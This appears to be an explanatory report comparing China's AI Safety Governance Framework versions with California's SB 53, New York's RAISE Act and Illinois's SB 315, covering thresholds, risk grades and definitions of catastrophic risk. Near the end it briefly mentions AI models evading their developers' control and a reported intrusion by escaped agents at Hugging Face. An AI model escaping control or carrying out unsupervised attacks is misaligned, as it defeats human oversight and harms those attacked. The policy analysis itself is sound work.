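# Catastrophic-risk provisions in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and in US state frontier AI laws

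## The documents compared and the legal force of each

Since 2024, officials in China and legislators in three US states have written provisions for the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, such as a weapon that kills many people, a cyberattack on essential systems, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. A Chinese national standards committee lists such harms in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a guidance document with a new version each September. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws that apply to the companies building the largest AI models. Companies are not legally required to follow the Chinese framework, but they can face civil penalties for violating SB 53.

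A few terms recur in all of these texts. Under the state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of operations used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour; anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The state laws define "catastrophic risk" roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

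The word "framework" has two unrelated meanings here. TC260's framework is a public catalogue of risks and remedies for the whole AI industry, while the "frontier AI framework" in the state laws is a document that each large developer writes about itself.

### The Chinese framework and its authors

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) issues the Chinese framework. It ordinarily drafts technical standards, the detailed specifications that engineers and testers work from. Some English sources use its older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee.

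Accounts differ on which agency oversees TC260. According to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), the state news agency's report on the first version, the Standardization Administration formed the committee. The framework's title page still carries that agency's initials, SAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, places TC260 under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The two accounts are compatible if the standards agency is the formal parent and the CAC gives political direction. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) supports that reading, since it describes the drafting as done under the CAC's guidance.

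A third organisation, CNCERT/CC, is China's national computer emergency response centre, which Sheehan and Singer also place under the CAC. According to the CAC's announcement of the second version, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT/CC organised the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that drafted it, and the result is a "technical document" of TC260. Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, reported the same division of labour. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, along with laboratories, universities and technical institutes close to the government.

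The CAC named different partners for the third version. The announcement on Xinhua's website (新华网), *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, but not CNCERT/CC. The list gives only examples, so CNCERT/CC may still have contributed, but the change suggests that the CAC's own institutes led this time.

The word *anquan* in the Chinese title means both "safety" and "security". TC260's English text uses "safety", while Xinhua used "security governance". The double meaning helps explain why the document covers hallucinations (fluent but false answers) as well as stolen model data, terrorism and foreign export controls on chips.

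### What each version added

TC260 released Framework 1.0, with an official English translation, on 9 September 2024 at the annual China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou. Its stated purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) opens with principles, classifies the risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, turns to wider policy measures and ends with safety guidelines. Later versions keep this structure. The guidelines are for developers of models and algorithms, providers of AI services, users in key areas, and the general public.

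Framework 1.0 divides risks into two classes. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a hidden backdoor in a software library. Risks "in AI applications" come from how people use it, and range from false information online to help with building nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The text has no third class for indirect social and environmental effects, although Geopolitechs' summary of this version lists one. Framework 1.0 puts disruption of the social order and the possible loss of human control over AI under the ethical risks of application.

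Framework 2.0, which TC260 released in Kunming on 15 September 2025, added that third class. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from the office of a European standards expert posted to China, describes it as "derivative" risks from the mass adoption of AI, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. Framework 2.0 also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use the AI, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Framework 1.0 had mentioned only the grading of AI systems.

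TC260 also reorganized the guidelines in version 2.0 by stage of an AI system's life, from research through deployment and operation to everyday use, instead of by audience. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in that part. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and deployers should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. Version 2.0 also added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control, and an appendix of basic principles for trustworthy AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change of aim a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, as China Daily (2025) reported. The commentary was a sympathetic one on an official site, but Framework 3.0 did keep the principle as the last of its five.

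Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. Its drafters explain the revision by a change in the technology, from systems that answer questions to systems that carry out tasks. The application risks now include separate sections on AI agents (models that plan their own steps and use software tools to complete a job), embodied AI (AI that senses and acts through a machine such as a robot or vehicle), and the effect of AI on cybersecurity, which 1.0 covered in a single paragraph on the misuse of AI for attacks. Of the three appendices (on grading, agents and trustworthy AI), the one on agents fills about nine of fourteen pages in the Chinese text. Another section covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out a new technology under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes.

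Two small changes of wording matter more for catastrophic risk than the new sections do. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. By 2026, it had added risks to human survival and development. The opening statement of principles in 3.0 also includes a commitment, absent from the 1.0 principles, to study consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. TC260 sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic" there and commits only to studying norms, but it now uses the same expression that American legislators chose for their defined term.

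The AI Safety Governance Framework has given priority to the innovative development of AI since version 1.0. Version 3.0 calls promoting this development the first task and names risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance.

### What force the framework has

Lawyers and scholars who have studied the framework agree that it is not binding. According to DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview of Framework 1.0, it is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), from the law firm Haynes Boone, describes it as non-binding but helpful guidance. Sheehan and Singer also consider Framework 2.0 non-binding and compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

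Framework 3.0 is still not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products, according to interview excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The day after its release, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also spoke of recommendations when describing it, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

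Chinese officials nonetheless describe the framework in terms of supervision. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre conceded that there are still gaps in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Framework 3.0 does not itself create an inspection regime, so a regulator would need a separate legal power to compel such checks.

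The framework's weight also depends on its intended audience. The English translations and the reference to Xi's global initiative suggest that it was written for foreign readers, and a document meant mainly for diplomacy would be weak evidence of what Chinese regulators intend to do at home. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for 2.0 and rejected it. They cited its release at a domestic event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, and the record of 1.0, which led to Chinese technical standards within months. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. That forecast concerns later instruments and does not change the legal status of the framework itself.

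### The American statutes

California was the first state to attempt such a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut such a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by their actual use, so a small specialised model in a dangerous setting could fall outside it while the law gave the public a false sense of security.

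Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise on an alternative. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency over direct control of model releases. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, the law protect whistleblowers, outsiders evaluate models, and the state collect incident reports.

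Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took up much of this advice, and the successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) record many of the changes negotiated before it passed. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols, with a summary going to the Attorney General. The legislature removed this requirement, which was the part of the bill closest to the outside evaluation the experts wanted. It also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and dropped a provision letting the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

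Other changes strengthened the bill. The final version extends whistleblower protections from large developers to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. It also adds a requirement that large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. SB 53 also stops the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

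New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defined large developers by their spending on computing and, like SB 1047, forbade them to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it in the next session. The amendment of 27 March 2026 replaced most of the original with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended Act defines large developers by revenue, requires them to publish a frontier AI framework, and drops the general ban on deployment. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 often rest on the June text and no longer match the law on these points.

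Illinois became the third state in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315.

| Text | Dates | Authors | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | Released 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Guidance |
| Framework 2.0 | Released 15 September 2025 | TC260; CNCERT/CC organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance | Guidance |
| Framework 3.0 | Released 14 September 2026 | TC260, with CAC institutes and others, under the CAC's guidance | Guidance |
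| SB 1047 (California) | Veto on 29 September 2024 | California legislature; Senator Wiener's bill | None |
| California expert report | June 2025 | Working group that Governor Newsom convened | Advice |
| SB 53 (California) | Signature on 29 September 2025 | California legislature; Senator Wiener's bill | Statute, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Passage in June 2025, signature in December 2025, amendment on 27 March 2026 | New York legislature, with changes agreed with Governor Hochul | Statute, in force from 1 January 2027 |
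| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signature in July 2026 | Illinois legislature | Statute |

### How guidance differs from a statute

A statute creates duties, and a court can decide whether someone has breached them, so the statute has to specify exactly who owes what. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for model size, company revenue and harm because a developer facing a penalty is entitled to know whether the law covers it. Changing any of those numbers ordinarily requires another bill, passed by both houses and signed by the governor.

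TC260 does not face these constraints. In 2024 it could write that developers "should" strictly select training data to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, without specifying how strict the selection must be or what happens to companies that ignore the recommendation. It can address developers of very large models and members of the public who use chatbots in the same document. It can also revise the framework quickly, and it produced three versions in two years. However, nobody can take a developer to court for disregarding the framework, and someone harmed by an AI system cannot base a claim on a breach of the framework alone.

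The line between binding and voluntary texts is less clear in practice than in principle. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its frontier AI framework how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and then to implement that framework. Developers mostly choose the framework's content themselves, so a voluntary standard can acquire legal consequences through a company's own published commitment. Chinese guidance usually gains force when a regulator adopts its substance in a binding rule or standard, and companies have much less say over the wording.

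## Which developers and models each document covers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers that train a model above a fixed size, and most of their requirements apply to developers that also have large revenues. TC260's framework sets no such thresholds and grades risks instead.

### The computing test

The two statutes define a frontier model in the same words. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the California law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model has broad training data, produces a general range of outputs and can be adapted to many different tasks. A model that only predicts protein shapes would fall outside the law however much computing its training took, because it is not general.

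Both statutes add up the operations used in every stage of training, along with those used for any "other material modifications" by the developer. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a very large body of text and other data. They then move on to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt adjusts its weights. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model. If the statutes counted only pre-training, the company could stay below the threshold by moving work to the later stages.

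The definition does not specify whether to count failed experiments or the computing used to generate artificial training data, so two companies near the threshold could do the same work and arrive at different totals. It also sets no numerical precision, so an 8-bit calculation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit one takes far less hardware.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, so it can know its status before the model exists. The rule is less clear for a company that modifies someone else's model. For example, a firm might download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. If the original training took 9 × 10^25 operations and the firm adds 2 × 10^25, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer depends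 on how much computing "the person has used", and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, the modified model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer, so nobody has duties for it.

The threshold can be illustrated with a cluster of chips that each peak at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. Clusters do not sustain their peak speed during training, so this example assumes 40 per cent of it.

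| Chips in the cluster | Sustained operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 | about 8 years |
| 20,000 | 8 × 10^18 | about 145 days |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | about 29 days |

A company with 100,000 chips can cross the compute threshold in a month, but a university group or an ordinary start-up with a thousand chips will not cross it by accident.

### The revenue test and the duties of each tier

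A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue can come from any line of business in any country. A frontier developer with no sales is therefore a large one if a big retailer owns it, but usually not if its rich investors hold only minority stakes. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027.

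Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also have a frontier AI framework, include summaries of its risk assessments in the model reports, and regularly send the state summaries of its internal use of models. New York also requires a disclosure statement, which covers the company's ownership, and a charge that pays for the office running the law.

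In both states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the penalty clauses do not apply to it. In California, SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover employees of smaller frontier developers and let them go to court.

California's legislature wrote in its findings that the lighter treatment was meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the revenue test also gives lighter treatment to companies at the frontier that have little revenue. The legislature partly acknowledged this problem in another finding, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

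### What New York dropped and whom it exempts

According to a client alert on the legal publishing site JD Supra, the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs to give them similar abilities, if their own computing costs exceeded $5 million. The duties fell on "large developers", which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) defines as those that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total.

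In her memorandum on signing the bill, Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The March 2026 amendment removed the spending tests and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the separate coverage of distilled models. A distilled model can still be a frontier model if its own training passes 10^26 operations, but distillation is attractive because it takes far fewer.

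Law firms mostly describe the amendment as a narrowing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, for example, says that fewer companies now count as large frontier developers. The amended Act is broader on one point, because its threshold in operations does not change with the price of chips. At the sustained speed assumed above, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, and the original Act would have covered the model. At $1.40, the same run costs about $97 million, and the original Act would not have covered the model.

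New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has few exemptions. According to the New York State Senate's bill text, the Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, or to the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project that the state helps to fund, and its institute. It also excludes government agencies, because its definition of a "person" covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no equivalent exemption for academic institutions. In principle, a private university in California that trained a frontier model would therefore have to publish a report on it.

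Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState suggests this wording could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states.

### The Chinese risk grades

Framework 1.0 came closest to a threshold of the American kind. In section 5.1, TC260 proposed registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in specific industries and sectors. It gave no number and did not name the industries. It also did not specify whether computing capacity meant the computing used in training or the hardware that runs the finished system. The one condition attached to registration was that these systems should have safety protection from design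 through maintenance.

The same paragraph proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to their grade. Framework 2.0 turned this into five risk grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious (the middle three names are SESEC's translations). The grades are based on application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. TC260 kept these three dimensions in the governance principles of Framework 3.0, which call for grading risks and then matching the response to the grade.

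Only one of the three dimensions, the level of intelligence, describes the model, while the other two depend on how people use it. A hospital that uses a model to answer questions about visiting hours would face very different risks from one that uses the same model to set drug doses, and a pilot in one ward would carry very different risks from a nationwide service. Under the state laws, neither hospital's use affects whether the model is a frontier model, and the developer's status depends on its training run and its finances.

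This difference is an advantage for the Chinese approach when a modest model is used for a dangerous task. Governor Newsom made much the same point in his veto of SB 1047. The difference is a disadvantage when the danger comes from the model's general abilities rather than a particular use. A developer that has just finished training a model has no scenario or users yet, so only the level of intelligence would count towards a high grade, even if the model could help design a pathogen.

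### The draft grading standard

The five grades are guidance, and TC260 has been developing a national standard with a method companies can use to grade their own products. In September 2025, when it released Framework 2.0, the committee was still inviting experts to join the drafting, according to SESEC. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, dates the draft for public comment to 15 July 2026.

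The draft is for developers and operators of AI applications. According to China Briefing (2026), a company first classifies its application by scenario (the sector and setting), task (for example generating content, supporting a decision or controlling a machine), and the system's capability and autonomy. It then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and assigns one of five levels. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition together with derivative risks, and ethics.

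Under the draft, an application's overall grade is the highest risk level it receives in any domain. For example, an application that controls valves in a chemical plant would be graded a major risk if it posed a major physical risk, even if its information and ethical risks were low. This rule matters for catastrophic harm because low risks in some domains cannot offset a severe risk in another.

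The draft keeps two of the framework's three dimensions for classification but replaces scale of use with task. Scale could still affect classification through severity, since a failure that reaches a million users does more harm than one that reaches ten.

The draft's current stage is uncertain. China Briefing says that comments are open until 13 September 2027 and notes that fourteen months is unusually long. *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, gives the same date and lists the standard as in consultation. However, 13 September 2026 would be exactly sixty days after the draft came out, which is the usual comment period for Chinese draft standards. The year may be a mistake that one source copied from the other or that both took from the same notice. If so, the comment period has closed and TC260 is revising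 the text. Either way, the standard is not final, and Framework 3.0 came out in September 2026 without a finished method for its grades.

Even the final version will probably be a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. China Briefing still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they judge compliance with binding laws, and state-owned companies to include it in their tenders. It also suggests that China could later attach filing or licensing duties to the higher grades. A company's grade would then work much like the American tiers, except that a company could lower its grade by redesigning the application or limiting its use, while a developer can't bring a model back below 10^26 operations after training it.

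### Three developers under each text

The tests are easier to compare when applied to particular companies. The three below are hypothetical.

The large American laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earns several billion dollars a year and has users in every state. It is a large frontier developer under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act covers it because its model operates in New York, even if the company trained the model elsewhere. The risks and remedies in TC260's framework are as relevant to its products as to any other developer's, but a Chinese regulator would have little reason to use them unless the company offered a service in China.

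The small firm has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $40 million in revenue and no controlling owner. Both states treat it as a frontier developer in the lower tier. It must publish the short report and report incidents, but it does not need a frontier AI framework. The original RAISE Act would have made it a large developer with the full set of duties if its training run cost more than $100 million, as a run of this size probably would. Under the current laws, it would move to the upper tier if a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of it. The Chinese grades do not depend on revenue, so a dangerous application with many users gets a high grade whatever the firm earns.

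The Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, and Americans download them or use the model through a website. Neither state law excludes foreign companies. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers in California and may therefore apply outside the state. Under both laws, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which closely fits publishing weights. New York's geographical limit is also easy to meet, since the model operates in the state as soon as someone runs it there. Revenue outside the United States counts, so a laboratory inside a conglomerate such as Alibaba would meet the $500 million test through its parent, though an independent Chinese start-up might not.

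Whether these laws cover a particular Chinese developer therefore depends mainly on how much computing it used. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, released enough detail about its V3 model of December 2024 to estimate this, and V3 was not a frontier model under the state laws. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight in use at any one moment) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The company also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final run. Even if every chip had worked at its 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second throughout, the total would be 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

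That estimate is almost two years old and does not cover the newest Chinese models, but it does show how large a model would have to be to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with 250 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would need about 7.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would put it over the threshold. A developer with 20,000 unrestricted chips could complete this training in about five months.

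A Chinese developer above the threshold must meet the statutes' requirements, but an American cloud company that only hosts the model has no such duties because it did not train the model. If the developer ignores the law, the state cannot hold anyone else in the supply chain responsible under these statutes.

The Chinese texts cover this developer most fully because it works in China, where regulators use them. In Framework 3.0, TC260 also warns that others can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy with an update. The grading standard fits the developer less well because it grades applications, and model weights have no scenario until someone builds a product on them. The company that builds the product would do the grading, and it may be in another country and have no reason to follow a Chinese standard.

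| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Framework 1.0 | Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0, with the draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American laboratory | Upper tier | Upper tier | Guidance applies; registration threshold has no number | Grade depends on each application |
| Small firm with a very large model | Lower tier, no civil penalties | Lower tier, no civil penalties | Same | Same; revenue is irrelevant |
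| Chinese open-weight developer below 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Same | Applications need grades; raw weights fit poorly |
| Chinese open-weight developer above 10^26 | Covered; tier depends on group revenue | Covered if the model is deployed or operating in New York; tier depends on group revenue | Same | Same as the row above |

### Whether a computing threshold goes out of date

Critics of a fixed computing threshold usually object that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10^25, in 2029. The law would still cover the largest new models, but by 2029 a company could match today's most dangerous model while staying far below the threshold. Distillation speeds up this decline in the computing needed.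 Over time the threshold also covers more companies, because cheaper and faster chips let more of them reach 10^26 operations, including some that are well behind the frontier by then.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of frontier developer. New York's new office can recommend changes to the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. Each state's legislature would have to act on these recommendations, which makes the process slow for a field that changes a lot in a year.

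The instructions to California's department help explain why legislators chose computing power anyway. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. A test of dangerous abilities would do badly on advance notice, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but a company can plan it in advance, and an outsider can roughly estimate it from the size of a cluster and the length of a run. The state laws leave it to developers in the upper tier to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which they must do in their frontier AI frameworks.

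This division of labour works as long as the most dangerous models are also among the largest. The criticism is correct about everything below the threshold, as the legislature acknowledged in its finding about smaller companies. The threshold is a defensible way to decide who must look for catastrophic risk today, but falling below it doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Whether grades without numbers can work

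The opposite complaint applies to the Chinese texts. A company reading Framework 1.0 could not tell whether its system had reached "a certain threshold". The five named grades do not solve this problem, because two careful assessors could disagree about whether a risk is considerable or major. The difficulty is partly scientific, since Framework 2.0 calls for an AI safety assessment system while the science of measuring AI risks remains immature in China and elsewhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It is hard to estimate the severity of an event that has never happened, and harder to estimate its probability.

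Qualitative grades are common in risk management, and the draft standard supplies much of what the framework lacked: a list of risks, an order of steps and a rule for combining the results. An operator of valves in a chemical plant can probably use it, because engineers have long experience with valve failures. The grades are least reliable for the risks that matter most here, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping its operators' control, because there is little experience with them.

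Numerical thresholds in the state laws determine who is covered, but a large frontier developer must still judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. Neither phrase has a numerical threshold, so two American laboratories could reach different conclusions about similar models, as could two Chinese assessors under China's framework.

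The lack of numbers does more harm when a grade has legal consequences. If China attaches licensing to the higher grades, a company on the border between two grades will want to know where the border is, and a regulator who wants discretion may prefer not to say. Until then, the grades can still help a company decide which of its products to examine first. It would be useful to have several independent teams grade the same applications before the standard becomes final. If their results were often two grades apart, TC260 would need more precise criteria.

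## Weapons, cyberattacks and the scale of harm each document names

Developers' duties in California and New York depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in both statutes. TC260's framework instead describes weapons misuse, cyberattacks and many lesser dangers in short paragraphs and recommends remedies.

### The size of the harm

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act both give the full definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work on a frontier model must "materially contribute" to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

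Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an incident with 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would pass the casualty threshold. This matters for weapons that injure more people than they kill. When members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, 13 people died and about 50 more were severely injured. An attack on that scale would pass the threshold only because injuries count. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States killed five people and made 17 others ill, too few to pass the threshold, although one FBI estimate put the total damage above $1 billion.

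Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen money and destroyed data can count. A fall in the value of equity does not count, so a developer can ignore any drop in a bank's share price after an attack. It is less clear whether lost business counts. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017, did $10 billion in damage, much of it from idle factories and delayed shipments. A court would have to decide how much of such a loss is damage to property.

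Under the single-incident rule, smaller harms cannot be added together to reach the threshold. If criminals used a model for a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Neither statute defines an incident, so malware released once that spreads through a thousand companies could still count as one. Gradual harms such as unemployment do not count, however large they become.

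The figures measure the size of a harm, not its probability. If a developer believes its model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. But neither statute specifies whether so small a chance is "material", so a developer could reasonably decide either way.

"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause. A weapons attack always involves people who gather materials and carry it out, so a definition that required the model to be the sole cause would never apply to one. The definition covers storing a model as well as developing, using and deploying it, so a developer has to consider what thieves could do with weights copied from its servers. The definition expressly excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion mostly repeats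 the main test, but it reassures a developer whose model was merely running on the same computer as a virus.

### The weapons and crimes on the list

The first kind of conduct on the list is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The phrase could mean help as good as a specialist would give, or help that lets a beginner do a specialist's work. A model might give the second kind of help without the first, for example by correcting a student's small mistakes in growing a dangerous bacterium. Any competent laboratory technician could have given each answer, but the student might end up with an expert's result.

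The list also covers a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The wording is conditional because criminal law applies to people and companies, and a model can't be guilty of murder. Theft includes theft by false pretence, so an unsupervised model that tricked a bank into transferring more than $1 billion would qualify. The last item is a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

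The requirement that nobody be supervising excludes many AI-assisted cyberattacks. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in hospital software but directed each step of the attack itself, this item would not cover the attack, even if more than 50 patients died. The weapons item has no such requirement and covers a model that helps a human attacker. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also covered models that gave people precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which would include the gang's attack, but the findings do not widen the definition.

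A person might also give an AI agent a target and leave it to work alone for two days. The item probably covers this, since nobody oversees the attack while it happens, but a developer could argue that choosing the target was meaningful human intervention. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An intrusion like that would fit the item if no human supervised it, but it is a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could foreseeably reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

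California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most accidents. If an AI system running a city's gas network misread a sensor and caused an explosion that killed 60 people, the definition would not cover it, because the system did not attack a computer, had no intent that would make the deaths murder, and did not evade its operators' control. The law's findings name "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but the definition covers few of them. It also excludes help with conventional explosives, however many people a bomb kills.

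### The exclusions

The first exclusion covers information from a model that is also publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model repeating a published article about a toxin does not count as a catastrophic risk. A developer cannot defend its chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

This exclusion could be very wide, because most of the facts needed to make a biological weapon are public somewhere. On a narrower reading, it would not cover a model that selects the relevant papers, puts the steps in order and explains why an experiment failed, because the model presents the information in a different form than a library does. The narrower reading fits the text better, since the exclusion concerns information and the weapons item concerns assistance.

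Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government", but not that of state or foreign governments. If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that killed hundreds of people, the risk of those deaths would not count.

*SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk, so a dangerous capability matters under the law only if it could lead to harm on the required scale.

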